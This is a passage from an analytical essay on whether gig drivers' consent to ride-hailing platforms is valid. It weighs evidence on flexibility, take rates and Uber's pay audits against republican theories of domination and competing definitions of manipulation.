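Surveys also find that people like flexible work but have complaints about it. University of Michigan-Flint's *Flexibility and Security* (2026) covers a representative sample of 1,021 residents of one Michigan county, of whom 220 had done gig work. Among these gig workers, 68% rated the experience positively and 12% negatively, and 90% thought gig work was great for people who want flexible schedules. But 44% were dissatisfied with the pay for each job, and 33% were satisfied. Only 2% of all the residents had driven for a ride-hailing app, so the results mostly reflect couriers, shoppers and people who do tasks online.

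In an online survey Ipsos conducted for Uber, 78% of drivers and couriers preferred being paid by the ride, with extra during surges and promotions, while 22% preferred a guaranteed flat hourly rate. This supports the claim that many workers want incentives. But the share who want them must depend on how high the flat rate is, since few people would choose surge pay over an hourly wage that earned them more than they make in their best weeks.

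### A game that salespeople had to play

Mollick and Rothbard (2013), in *Mandatory Fun*, tested what happens when managers introduce a game that workers did not invent. According to strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*, they studied 242 employees at a fast-growing technology firm and divided its salespeople into a group that had to join a contest and a control group that did not play. Professional developers helped design the game, which had a basketball theme. A sale to a promising lead was a "layup" worth a few points, and a sale from a cold call was a "jump shot" worth more. Large screens in the office showed animations when a team scored. After 18 days, the winning team got a bottle of champagne.

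The researchers measured consent by asking players whether they had followed the game closely, understood its rules and found it fair. Players who consented felt better about their work than the control group did, but closed no more deals. Those who did not consent felt worse, and their performance fell slightly. One sales representative called such games annoying and said "our goals are not a game". Winning made little difference to how people felt about the game.

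The experiment is better evidence about the game than about consent, because the researchers could decide who played but not who consented. People who already liked their jobs may have been more inclined to like the game. The researchers surveyed players at the start and the end, and adjusted for their tenure, their manager and how often they played games outside work, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, people consented more readily when the game seemed legitimate and they felt some control over what they did.

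The players could not refuse to take part, and nobody asked them whether they could. Consent in this study is therefore close to Burawoy's sense of the term, although understanding the rules is also part of valid consent. Compulsory games can backfire, so companies may lose little by letting workers decline them.

### Whether agreeing to a job covers what comes later

All the salespeople had agreed to work for the firm, but some still rejected the game. This fits a common objection to the defence from choice, which is that consent to a job need not cover every technique the employer later uses. A patient who agrees to an appendix operation has not agreed to have a kidney removed. Ana agreed to drive for pay, and perhaps to terms that let the company use her data, but she may never have considered a target that software calculates from her record.

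Defenders can answer that drivers consent far more often than employees do. Ana decides whether to drive before each trip, so she can ignore a new bonus she dislikes or stop driving. Employers also change their methods constantly, and no firm could operate if it needed everyone's agreement to each new message or screen colour.

This works well for the open offer, which Ana can see in full and turn down on its own. It works less well for the personalised one. When Ben accepts a trip, he agrees only to that trip. The company keeps using his record whether he accepts or declines, and he can avoid this only by leaving the platform. Hanna Krasnova, one of the researchers in *Algorithmic Management*, recommends that workers be able to negotiate which parts of their behaviour a company tracks, what it may infer and for what purpose. Ben would have a real choice about his history if he could refuse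 to let the company use it and still get the standard offer of $60 for 50 trips.

### Paternalism and its limits

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. Defenders of choice think it is paternalistic to claim that a contented driver is a victim of manipulation. Ana says she wanted to carry on, and a critic who has never met her says she is wrong about what she wanted. Most of the drivers Cameron interviewed liked the work or preferred it to their alternatives, and they know their own bills and families better than any researcher does. If a regulator banned trip bonuses to protect Ana, she would also lose the chance to earn $60, which she wants for good reason.

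John Stuart Mill, the classic opponent of paternalism, allowed an exception for some cases of ignorance in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, others may hold him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But this exception applies only when a warning is impossible. A company has plenty of time to tell Ben how it sets his target, so his ignorance is a better reason to inform him than to ban the bonus.

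The charge of paternalism is also much weaker when a rule restricts the company without limiting the worker's options. If the company had to remove the log-off prompt, Ana could still make a tenth trip for the same $9. She would lose only a message, and she could get the same information by checking her earnings. Banning the open offer of a bonus would take away her chance to earn $60. Someone who cares about Ana's choices therefore has a strong reason to defend the bonus but little reason to defend the prompt, unless drivers say they find it useful.

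Critics do not always contradict the workers they write about. The forum user who said that Uber's Quests felt like an addiction was describing his own experience. A critic who says that a company misled a happy worker is judging the company, and the worker might well agree once she had the facts.

### Preferences that adapt to poor options

A different worry is that people may come to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A driver who has only ever had jobs with rigid shifts and bad managers may come to think that steady pay always means giving up control of her time. Her preference for Uber would then be sincere, but it would partly reflect the jobs she has known.

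Some of the workers in Reyes-Pinilla and Freedman's report had few alternatives. One courier said that a regular nine-to-five job would be a problem because poor health would mean constantly calling off work. Flexible work is valuable to this courier partly because ordinary jobs accommodate illness so poorly, but given the jobs available, the courier is probably right to prefer it.

Defenders can add that everyone's preferences form under limits. If that were enough to discount them, critics could dismiss any choice they disliked, including a choice to join a union. A better test is whether people still see what their job lacks. The Michigan survey suggests that many do. Among gig workers, 70% supported a minimum earnings guarantee, compared with 60% of other residents, and their complaints about pay hardly suggest that they have stopped wanting what they can't get. Research by Berger and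 others, which Reyes-Pinilla and Freedman cite, also supports this view. It found that people who choose independent work report more satisfaction, while those who would rather have a traditional job report more stress. Adaptation may explain some drivers' contentment, but none of this evidence shows that it accounts for most of that contentment.

### Whose interests flexibility serves

David Weil was the lead expert witness for the Massachusetts attorney general in the case against Uber and Lyft. He accepts that people like to control when and where they work, but he calls the story that companies have built on this preference a myth. He thinks it benefits Uber and Lyft and threatens protections that workers fought hard to win, and he warns that it could spread with gig work into health care, hospitality and child care. For the trial he had access to company records that outside researchers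 almost never see, although his article uses only his public testimony. He was a witness for one side, but several of the studies in favour of flexibility also have ties to Uber.

Some economic evidence supports him. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues point out that Uber does not limit how many drivers may work at once, so earnings depend on what the most willing extra driver will accept. In their account, the freedom to work at any time leads to low and uncertain pay. Drivers bear much of that cost, while the company gets plenty of cars without paying for idle time.

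A defender can accept all this and still argue that most trades benefit both sides. A baker sells bread for profit, and the customer is glad to have it. If drivers gain $154 a week from choosing their hours, the company's motives don't reduce that gain.

Weil's argument is more damaging to the claim that drivers must choose between flexibility and protection. OnLabor's *Enough with the Flexibility Trope* argues that treating drivers as employees would not require companies to take away the drivers' flexibility. The law professor Cynthia Estlund expects that companies would respond by tightening control over hours. Sachs, in *Uber Flexibility and Employee Status*, concedes that they might, but argues that this would be the company's decision. The Massachusetts settlement shows that drivers can have at least some protections and still choose their own hours. Drivers there remain independent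 and get a minimum earnings floor, paid sick leave and money towards health insurance.

The estimates of flexibility's value cannot settle this dispute, because they compare Uber with less flexible work at the same pay. A driver who chooses Uber over a taxi shift shows that she prefers it, but if nobody has offered her Uber's hours with a guaranteed wage, her choice is no evidence that she would turn that offer down.

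## The case that dependence on the platform undermines consent

A driver may prefer Uber to every other job available to her and still have no say over what Uber will pay her next month. Philosophers in the civic republican tradition think her lack of control matters more than her preference. They define freedom as not being subject to another's uncontrolled power, so they think a worker can be unfree even if the company has never treated her badly.

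### Power that a company need not use

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, apply this idea to ride-hailing and food delivery. On their definition, a company dominates a worker if it can interfere with her choices in ways she cannot control. Interference includes removing an option or penalising one. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Philip Pettit, someone who can choose between X, Y and Z loses that choice if another person penalises Z, because she now chooses between X, Y and "Z-minus". This holds even if the penalty is small and she picks Z-minus anyway.

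Suppose the company starts sending worse trips to drivers who decline often. Ana can still decline, but she is now penalized for it. Platform.coop's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies* describes this pattern, in which workers who reject too many offers get lower reputation scores and then fewer chances to earn. On the republican definition, though, the company dominates Ana even if it has never done this, as long as it could start and she could not stop it. Good pay doesn't change this, because she has no control over whether it will last. For the same reason, Muldoon and Raekstad distrust voluntary pledges to do better, in which a company says how it intends to use its power without giving any of it up.

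Muldoon and Raekstad list three powers that managers hold over workers, and argue that software increases all of them: controlling information, deciding who does which task and how, and assessing people to reward or punish them. A human supervisor can watch and correct only so many people, while an app can change the pay for trips across a whole city in real time. A supervisor may also bend a rule for a worker who explains her situation, which is harder when she can get only a template reply. Muldoon and Raekstad attribute the domination to the owners and managers who install the software and keep it running, not to the software itself.

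Their evidence comes from other people's studies, and some of it is out of date. They cite research from 2016 in which Uber hid the passenger's destination until the driver had accepted, but Uber has since changed this in much of the United States with Upfront Fares. Their main argument, however, needs only the premises that a platform can change what each option pays and that workers cannot control how it does so. Few people dispute the first premise. The second is more contested, since a driver who can easily leave has some control.

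Whether a bonus counts as a reward depends on what the worker would have earned without it, and the company decides that too. A bonus less obviously interferes with anyone when it improves one option and leaves the others as they were, but the company can cut regular pay at the same time. Suppose it cuts what Ana nets from $9 to $8 a trip in the same week that it offers her $60 for 50 trips. If she completes 50, she earns $460, which is $10 more than 50 trips would have earned her before. If she stops at her usual 45, she earns $360 instead of $405, so the change shown on her screen as a bonus amounts to a $45 penalty for keeping her old hours.

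Hickson (2023), in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, argues that defending gig work as the freedom to choose when and where to work obscures threats of this kind. Drivers value this flexibility highly, and it does give them power over their hours, but not over their rate of pay.

### Criteria that workers cannot see

Hatim Rahman's 2021 article *The Invisible Cage* describes working under rules that a platform keeps secret and keeps changing. Rahman studied an online platform for freelancers for more than three years. The platform had introduced a score with an undisclosed formula because it wanted ratings that distinguished good freelancers from the rest. Freelancers knew the score affected which clients they got, but they could not work out how to raise it, so some experimented and others did less on the platform to avoid lowering their score. Their response depended partly on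 how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had already dropped.

A platform has a fair reason to keep its scoring formula secret, since freelancers who knew it could inflate their scores, making the scores less informative to clients. But the platform could still tell workers when the criteria change, or let an auditor whom the workers trust inspect the criteria.

Secrecy also affects people whom the platform may never have penalised. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) held a workshop with 15 British Uber drivers. One said that when no requests arrive, he wonders whether the system is ignoring him because he has just rejected two, and concludes, "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". Nobody in the workshop could show that Uber punishes rejections in this way. His case is probably the best illustration of why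 republicans care about power that nobody uses, because if Uber does not punish rejections, he is still giving up his freedom to refuse over a penalty that doesn't exist, and he has no means of finding out.

The philosopher Celentano sees more room for workers' agency, which she thinks they can regain by tricking the system. The games that Uber's drivers invented are examples of this. A driver who collects a surge bonus and spends it in the next town has made her own plan and carried it out, and treating her only as a victim would miss that. But her success may not make her any less dominated. Longhauling lasted until Uber changed how it set pay, and the drivers had no say in the change. Republican theorists have long made a similar point about the servant who gets his way by flattering his master, since he may live quite well but has to keep flattering.

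### Pay that differs between drivers

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal extends the argument from ratings to wages. She describes platforms that pay individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and draw on data about location, demand and each worker's behaviour. She uses "discrimination" in its economic sense, as when an airline charges two passengers different fares for the same flight, but stresses that many of these workers are immigrants or belong to racial minorities.

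She also compares such pay to gambling, and Binns and colleagues take up her phrase "algorithmic gamblification". Drivers on a fixed rate per mile and minute could not know which trips they would get, but they knew how the company would calculate their pay. Under trip-by-trip pricing, they see the pay for one request and have to guess whether the next will be better. They gamble mainly when they decline a request and wait, because they know what accepting it would pay. The company knows far more than they do about which requests are likely to come next. Muldoon and Raekstad add that drivers must guess how their answer will affect later offers.

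Parts of Dubal's account are well documented. In its 2019 experiment, DiDi chose a bonus programme for each driver, and Uber now prices each trip separately. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in an early 2024 earnings call, quoted by Binns and colleagues, that the focus was on "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" or their behaviour. So drivers' records influence which trips they see, or at least Uber wanted them to.

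Uber may also pay a driver less for a given trip because her record suggests she would accept less, but this is an inference. Khosrowshahi spoke of estimates for every trip "based on the driver", which could refer to her past behaviour or only to her distance from the passenger. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare what Uber offers two drivers for the same trip at the same moment, when both are equally far away and only their histories differ. Trip records do not allow this comparison because they contain only the pay of the driver who took the trip.

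Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) denies that the company personalises rider prices or bases them on riders' individual behaviour. It does not make the same denial about drivers' pay. Whether Uber personalises pay remains open, since the comment was responding to a report mainly about rider prices.

### The Oxford audit of British drivers

The most detailed evidence on Uber's pay comes from Britain, where data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds on them. Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes these requests for gig workers, to analyse more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and extended it across the country by that summer. The system sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

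| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying a passenger, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's take rate, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's take rate, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour on a trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The two rows on pay compare the year before the change with the year after and leave out drivers' fuel, insurance and maintenance costs. The figures on what Uber keeps per hour compare longer periods separated by a gap, because fare data for the year before the change were missing.

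Hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting for a request counts as work, as a British employment tribunal decided it should, and by 3% if it doesn't. The share of logged-in time for which Uber paid, found by dividing the first row by the second, dropped from about 60% to 53%. If it had stayed at 60%, pay per logged-in hour would have fallen only to about £21.50, so longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the loss. Waits can lengthen because more drivers join or fewer passengers travel, even if the software prices trips the same way. But Uber decides how many drivers to admit, and one driver in the workshop pointed out that keeping them all on the road costs the company nothing.

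Uber's mean share of fares remained stable, as the company has said, but it could still keep more money because it took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50 in all. If it keeps 10% of the small fare and 40% of the large one, its mean share is still 25%, but it keeps £17. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the data. On some trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, and on others it kept over half the fare. Drivers also earned less per minute on the trips where Uber kept a larger share.

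The change affected drivers differently. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, apparently before adjusting for inflation. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The two groups had earned similar amounts before and did not clearly differ in hours or experience. This is what one would expect if the software had started treating drivers differently, but it could also happen if some areas or times of day became more profitable than others. The drivers whose pay rose accepted slightly more of the requests they received. That counts a little against the suspicion that Uber pays drivers less if they readily accept requests, though these drivers may have accepted more because they were getting better requests.

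The evidence that Uber drivers' pay became harder to predict is mixed. A model trained on 2021 data, using more than 60 facts about each trip, explained about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 data did much worse on 2023 than guessing the average would have done. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned about pay over the years may no longer help them. Yet in their results, a model trained on 2017 data explained about 79% of the variation in 2023, and one trained on 2023 data did even better on 2024, so pay evidently did not become random. The pricing rules changed, but a change in the records may explain part of the 2022 model's failure, since Uber altered how it recorded fares and charges in February 2022.

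The drivers had also volunteered through an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices, so people with grievances may be over-represented. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed during the same period. The spread in take rates, however, follows directly from setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately.

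### American take rates and Uber's replies

The highest American figures come from Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reported his analysis in June. He examined nine years of records from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who had completed about 50,000 trips between them. About ten years ago, Uber took no more than 20% of each fare, and drivers' pay rose and fell with what passengers paid. Pay and fares began to diverge in 2019, when Uber cut driver pay, and diverged much further in 2022 after it adopted upfront pricing. By 2026, Uber was taking more than 50% of fares in some cities.

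According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026), all three had driven in the same city for at least five years and mostly did ordinary or mid-tier rides. This makes it easier to compare one year with another but doesn't make the three typical. They also used GigU, an app for analysing earnings, which put them in touch with Sherman. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog (2026) presents his result as the average take rate in many US cities, which data from three drivers cannot establish. The 50,000 trips show very precisely what happened to these drivers, but adding more trips from the same three would not make the result any more informative about other drivers.

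A larger American sample shows a different trend. For *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado drivers' union to build a tool that collects trip records directly from drivers' accounts. Across 76,625 Uber rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024, the average take rate was 30%. It peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. These figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers left out trips on which Uber lost money. Drivers who were asked to guess the rate said 55% on average, but the actual rate for those drivers was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair.

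Drivers Union's *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) found that the amount Uber kept per trip in Seattle rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024. The union has an interest in the result, as Uber does in its own figures. The dollar amount can also rise because trips get longer or insurance gets more expensive.

Much of the dispute is about how to count expenses. In an example from NELP's *Unpacking Uber and Lyfts Predatory Take Rates* (2025), by an American workers' rights group, Uber recorded a take rate of 17% although the driver received only 45% of what passengers paid. Uber attributed the remaining 38% to taxes and operating expenses. NELP counts that money as part of Uber's share, which brings the share to 55%. It points out that Uber does not subtract the driver's own expenses, such as petrol and repairs, from the driver's stated share.

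Uber says its US take rate after insurance has been around 20% for years. It argues that states require the insurance and that its cost per trip rose by more than half within a few years. This is a reasonable objection to counting the whole difference between fare and pay as Uber's gain, but it does not fully explain Sherman's figures. Uber says insurance took 15% of the average fare in Texas and 17% in Florida at the end of 2025. Adding these to 20% gives 35% and 37%, well short of 50%. Taxes and local fees may account for some of the rest, and so may the choice of drivers. Jalopnik adds that part of the insurance money goes to an insurer Uber owns, and that one driver found the charge varied between nearly identical trips.

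Uber's strongest criticism is of the Consumer Reports test, which seated riders and drivers in the same room. Drivers earn less when the passenger is close by, so the test exaggerated Uber's usual share. Uber is right about this, but the studies by Sherman, by Calacci and colleagues, and by the Oxford team all used records of ordinary trips, so the criticism does not apply to them.

According to Uber's *How can pricing serve riders and drivers?*, the company's share of fares varies because it commits to a price before the trip, and its fee shrinks if the journey takes longer than predicted. That accounts for some variation in both directions, but it does not by itself explain why Uber takes a larger share of expensive fares.

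Drivers can earn more per trip before costs even as their share of what passengers pay falls. *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026), by Gridwise, a company that sells data on gig work, reports that drivers' average gross pay reached a record $15.78 a trip in the second quarter of 2026. Uber's fees per trip rose faster than its fares over the same year. Longer waits between trips can still leave drivers with less per hour. On the evidence so far, drivers' terms worsened in Britain after 2023. In the United States, Uber's cut is well above the old 20% if one counts insurance, but it is uncertain how far above and whether it is still rising.

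### Whether earlier acceptance covers later terms

None of these figures shows that Uber manipulated anyone, since a company can be honest about a pay cut or mislead drivers while raising their pay. But the audits do affect how much a driver's agreement from several years ago can justify today.

In 2016, Uber passengers paid a fixed price but drivers still earned by the mile and minute, so drivers earned less if they found a shorter route. Uber responded that drivers agree to its pay policy when they sign up (Fortune, 2016). One driver in the Oxford workshop, who had complained about a trip, recalled being told "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". The first response relies on the driver's consent to the policy, and the second on consent to the trip. If the policy has changed beyond recognition since the driver signed up, Uber can rely only on consent to the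 trip.

Accepting a trip is good evidence that the driver found it worth making that evening, but not that she would have agreed to the job on these terms, because she may since have taken on costs she cannot get out of. Suppose Ana could earn $2,000 a month in a shop. Driving would bring in $2,600, or $2,100 after the $500 lease on a suitable car, so she leases the car and starts driving. A year later, new pay rules reduce the $2,600 to $2,300. Driving now leaves her $1,800, so she would have chosen the shop had she known about the cut. But she owes the lease either way, and moving to the shop would leave her only $1,500, so she keeps driving and accepts every reasonable trip.

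Economists call this a hold-up problem. In this example the company could cut her earnings almost to $2,000 without losing her, although she would never have started for less than $2,500. Someone who saw only her hours would conclude that she was content with the new terms. A driver in the workshop described dynamic pricing in a similar way, saying they had all agreed to it "because we do not have any other option".

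A defender can reply that nobody promised Ana $2,600 forever, that she knew fares change, and that a driver who wants certainty can look for a salaried job. This is a fair answer to small changes she could foresee, but a weak one to a change in the whole method of setting pay, because a person can hardly weigh a risk nobody has described to her. And if she did agree to whatever terms the company might choose later, she agreed to the uncontrolled power that republicans object to.

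### Whether the argument condemns every job

If domination alone made consent invalid, hardly any employment contract would be valid. Muldoon and Raekstad accept much of this. They follow the nineteenth-century American labour republicans, who argued that workers have to work for someone, that employers then dictate the contract, and that employers also direct the work. Muldoon and Raekstad think platforms extend a power that ordinary employers already have. Yet a night guard who turned down other offers and read her contract carefully has given valid consent by any usable standard, even though her manager decides which doors she checks.

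Not all republicans go this far. Muldoon and Raekstad acknowledge that Pettit and Robert Taylor think competitive markets or a basic income could give workers considerable control over their work. They attribute Pettit's disagreement to his view of how the capitalist economy works, not to his idea of freedom. A boss has little power over a worker who can quickly move to an equally good job, so how far he dominates her depends on empirical facts about local jobs, savings and contracts.

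The argument is more useful when treated as a matter of degree, by asking how much a company can change, how quickly, and what a worker loses by objecting or leaving. By this measure, platforms are not worse than standard jobs in every respect. An office worker usually knows her monthly salary, but her manager may be able to call her in on a Saturday, whereas a driver can refuse to work on Saturday but cannot predict what it will pay. Muldoon and Raekstad claim that platforms often exercise more control than employers do in some standard jobs. This is plausible for pay and information, but much less so for hours.

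Dependence does not rule out honest persuasion either. If the company truthfully tells Ana that a nearby concert ends at half past nine, she has a good reason to stay out whether or not she needs the money for rent. People who depend entirely on one hospital can still consent to an operation that the surgeon has explained properly. Ethics committees look harder at research on prisoners because it is difficult to tell whether a prisoner agrees freely or fears the consequences of refusing, but they do not assume that prisoners can never consent. Dependence on a platform is likewise a reason to check that workers can refuse its offers without penalty.

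### What would reduce the power

In the lease example, Ana's company can take up to $600 a month from her before she leaves. Letting her return the car without charge would reduce this to $100, because she would leave as soon as driving brought in less than $2,500. A second app offering the equivalent of $2,550 would reduce it further, to $50, if she could move there without starting again at the bottom. Portable ratings would help with that, but she would also carry any unfair rating with her, so she would need a way to challenge it.

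Being able to quit protects a driver only if losing her would hurt the company. The Oxford drivers believed that Uber had far more drivers than it needed, so one departure would make little difference. Even then, a single rate for everyone can protect drivers who can't leave. If enough drivers would quit below $2,500, a company that must pay everyone the same has to pay at least that much, and Ana benefits even though she can't afford to go. If the company can set pay individually, it can pay the others enough to stay and still cut Ana's pay.

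Bargaining gives some control to workers who cannot leave. The Verge's *Ride sharing* (2026) reports that the new App Drivers Union represents 70,000 drivers in one state and can negotiate pay, benefits and the rules for closing accounts. It is the first officially recognised union of Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States. A union contract could stop the company changing pay at will, but only for the kinds of pay it covers. If it set a minimum rate per mile but did not cover bonuses, the company could still give Ben a higher bonus target than Ana. A rule against removing drivers without good reason would also limit the company's power. New York City passed one, and The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) describes the suit that Uber and Lyft brought to block it.

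Muldoon and Raekstad prefer platforms that workers own. In co-operatives such as CoopCycle, a European federation of couriers, members can decide together what the software should aim for and what counts as an acceptable delivery time. But Muldoon and Raekstad also note that a co-operative has to compete with companies that pay less and advertise more, and that its own managers may start to dominate members who don't take part in decisions. Christiaens (2024) also sees worker-owned platforms as the way to give workers more autonomy, but warns that they face serious challenges. Voting may not help every member either, since a majority of part-time drivers could well approve higher targets for people like Ben.

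A right to comment is weaker than any of these. Operators at Banki, the Hungarian factory, had that right, but management still adopted most of the rate cuts its engineers proposed.

### The three offers under the domination test

If the company can change pay, access or ranking at will, it dominates Ana whichever offer she receives, and withdrawing a particular offer would not free her. The three cases still differ in how much each adds to the company's power.

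The open offer adds little and may even reduce it. The company commits to published terms for one week and cannot change them for a driver it expects to work anyway. Everyone sees the same target, so drivers can compare it with last week's and complain together if it has risen. But the promise ends on Sunday. If the company cut base pay on Monday, next week's identical bonus could become the kind of disguised penalty described earlier, and drivers who had come to rely on the $60 would suffer most.

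A republican would object most to the personalised offer, because it depends on the company knowing each driver's record while drivers know nothing of each other's terms, and because it lets the company change Ben's target without affecting anyone who might object. Ben can't contest a decision he doesn't know about. Ana's target happens to suit her, but she is in the same position because the software may set it at 55 next month. A republican would therefore object to the offer even if both drivers earned more under it. Telling them how it works would let them complain, but they would gain control only if the company had to take their complaints into account, or if they could choose the standard offer instead.

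The log-off prompt is the hardest for republicans to fault. It removes no option, and Ana can stop without penalty. If she has savings and a second job, she can tap the button and forget the message. But if she needs this week's money and suspects that drivers who stop early get fewer requests the next day, the same words may look to her like a warning. The company could remove that fear by publicly promising never to use log-offs in allocating trips and letting an outsider check, but the app would still be showing her a $90 target she never set.

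## What makes an influence manipulative

Suppose the company promises never to penalize drivers for logging off, and an outside auditor confirms that it keeps this promise. Many people would still call the $90 message manipulative. They cannot be objecting to a lie or a threat, because the message is true and Ana can go offline with one tap.

Medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation makes consent invalid, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Its examples of tactics ordinarily called manipulative include charm, guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and exaggeration. It is hard to say what charm and nagging have in common, and the answer affects whether the $90 message counts as manipulation.

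### Influence that the target cannot see

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. They compare it with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a car dealer who wants her sales team to work late. She could point out that customers shop later on long summer days, or offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the team can see what she is doing and decide whether staying is worth it. If she threatens to sack anyone who leaves, she may be coercing them, but they still know exactly why they are staying, which they would not fully know if she manipulated them.

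Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. Your friends would feel better about their own drinking if you joined in, so they keep putting excellent martinis in front of you until you have one. Susser and colleagues hold that these friends have not manipulated you, because you knew what they were doing. Now suppose that other friends hear you plan to spend the evening drinking. They know you worry about your weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. You would agree that this was the better decision, but if you later learned why the articles had appeared, you would probably feel that your friends had steered you.

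That feeling is the best argument for the account. Once you know that someone wants you to do something, you can consider that and resist if you like, so the decision is still yours. You can't do this with an influence you don't know about.

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who developed the idea of the nudge with Richard Thaler, objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because people can reasonably assume roughly why the warnings are there. But if it turned out that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce them, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the real influence would have been hidden and the public could fairly feel manipulated.

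A more serious objection is that some manipulation seems to happen in the open. For example, people usually notice a guilt trip. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues answer that he coerced her if she could not resist, and that she simply acted on bad reasons if she could.

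This answer is hard to accept. The employee threatened nothing and left his colleague free to say no, so "coercion" is an odd word for what he did. Calling it "bad reasons" groups him with someone who sincerely offers a weak argument. He picked his method because he knew where his colleague was weak, and that seems to be what is wrong with it, whether or not the colleague noticed.

### How the hiddenness test applies to drivers

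Susser and colleagues apply their account to several of Uber's practices. They call it clearly manipulative to intentionally mislead drivers with heat maps that mix current demand with predictions. They are less troubled by the feature that lines up the next trip before the current one ends. Drivers may feel pressed for time, but they probably understand what is happening.

They also considered the messages that Uber sent to drivers who were trying to log off, including one that read "Make more money, don't stop now!" They write that these messages exploit people's preoccupation with goals but are not manipulative, because the messages are neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if a company secretly matched the goals to a driver's upcoming bills.

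By this reasoning Ana's log-off prompt is not manipulative either, though the case is closer than Susser and colleagues suggest. Ana can see the message, but she can't see that the app picked $90 because she had already earned $81. If she thinks $90 is a meaningful figure, such as what drivers usually earn in a day, she misunderstands what is influencing her. The prompt is also fairly well targeted, since it reaches one driver as she tries to stop and uses a number based on her own earnings.

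The open offer is easy to classify, because a bonus with published terms works just like the car dealer's overtime pay. The personalised offer is harder. Ana and Ben know that the company is paying them to make more trips, but they don't know that software set their targets from their records. If drivers reasonably assume that a bonus has the same terms for everyone, the company is exploiting that assumption, much as the alcohol industry exploits people's trust in health warnings. If most drivers already expect individual targets, little is hidden. The same offer could therefore stop being manipulative as drivers learn from forums that targets are individual, even if the company changes nothing.

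### What happens when people know about a nudge

An influence that works only because it is hidden should weaken when people know about it. Researchers have tested this with defaults, the options that apply unless a person changes them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document setting out what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Some forms favoured prolonging life by default, and others comfort. They told some participants about the default before they chose. They told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The defaults influenced people's choices despite the disclosure.

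Bruns and colleagues found something similar in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). In their laboratory experiment, a default amount increased how much money people gave to climate protection. Telling participants that the default might influence them, explaining its purpose, or doing both did not significantly reduce its effect.

These results are less surprising than they sound. People who know about a default may still keep it because they take it as advice or because changing it is a bother. The two experiments also tested only single choices, one of them hypothetical, so they cannot predict how a tired driver would respond to a message she sees every night.

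The results have different implications under different definitions of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alan Strudler, who considers an influence manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. A default that works equally well after disclosure does not fit this description. The experiments settle much less for Susser and colleagues, who think a hidden influence interferes with a person's decision even if she would have decided the same way without it. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without asking does something wrong even if the patient would have agreed.

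A company could run a similar experiment with the log-off prompt. Suppose 1,000 drivers tap the button to go offline and see no message, and 200 of them keep driving. Another 1,000 see the prompt, and 300 keep driving. A third 1,000 see the prompt with a line explaining that the app chose the target because it is just above what they have earned. If only 210 of them keep driving, nearly all of the prompt's effect depended on drivers not knowing how the app chose the target.

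If 290 keep driving, most of the effect remains after disclosure, but the reason would still be unclear. Drivers might enjoy having a small goal, or they might feel drawn to it even though they think it's silly. The company could learn more by asking each driver whether to keep the prompt or turn it off. Just offering a setting would not be enough, because many people leave settings unchanged.

An influence that still works after it is disclosed is not necessarily legitimate. Announcing a guilt trip, for example, doesn't make it any kinder. But disclosure gives people a chance to object, as Ben could if he learned that his target came from his record.

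### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) rejects hiddenness as the test of manipulation because a person may know that someone is tempting her or playing on her emotions, and the manipulation may still work. If an influence can lead people astray even when they notice it, the fault may lie in where it leads them.

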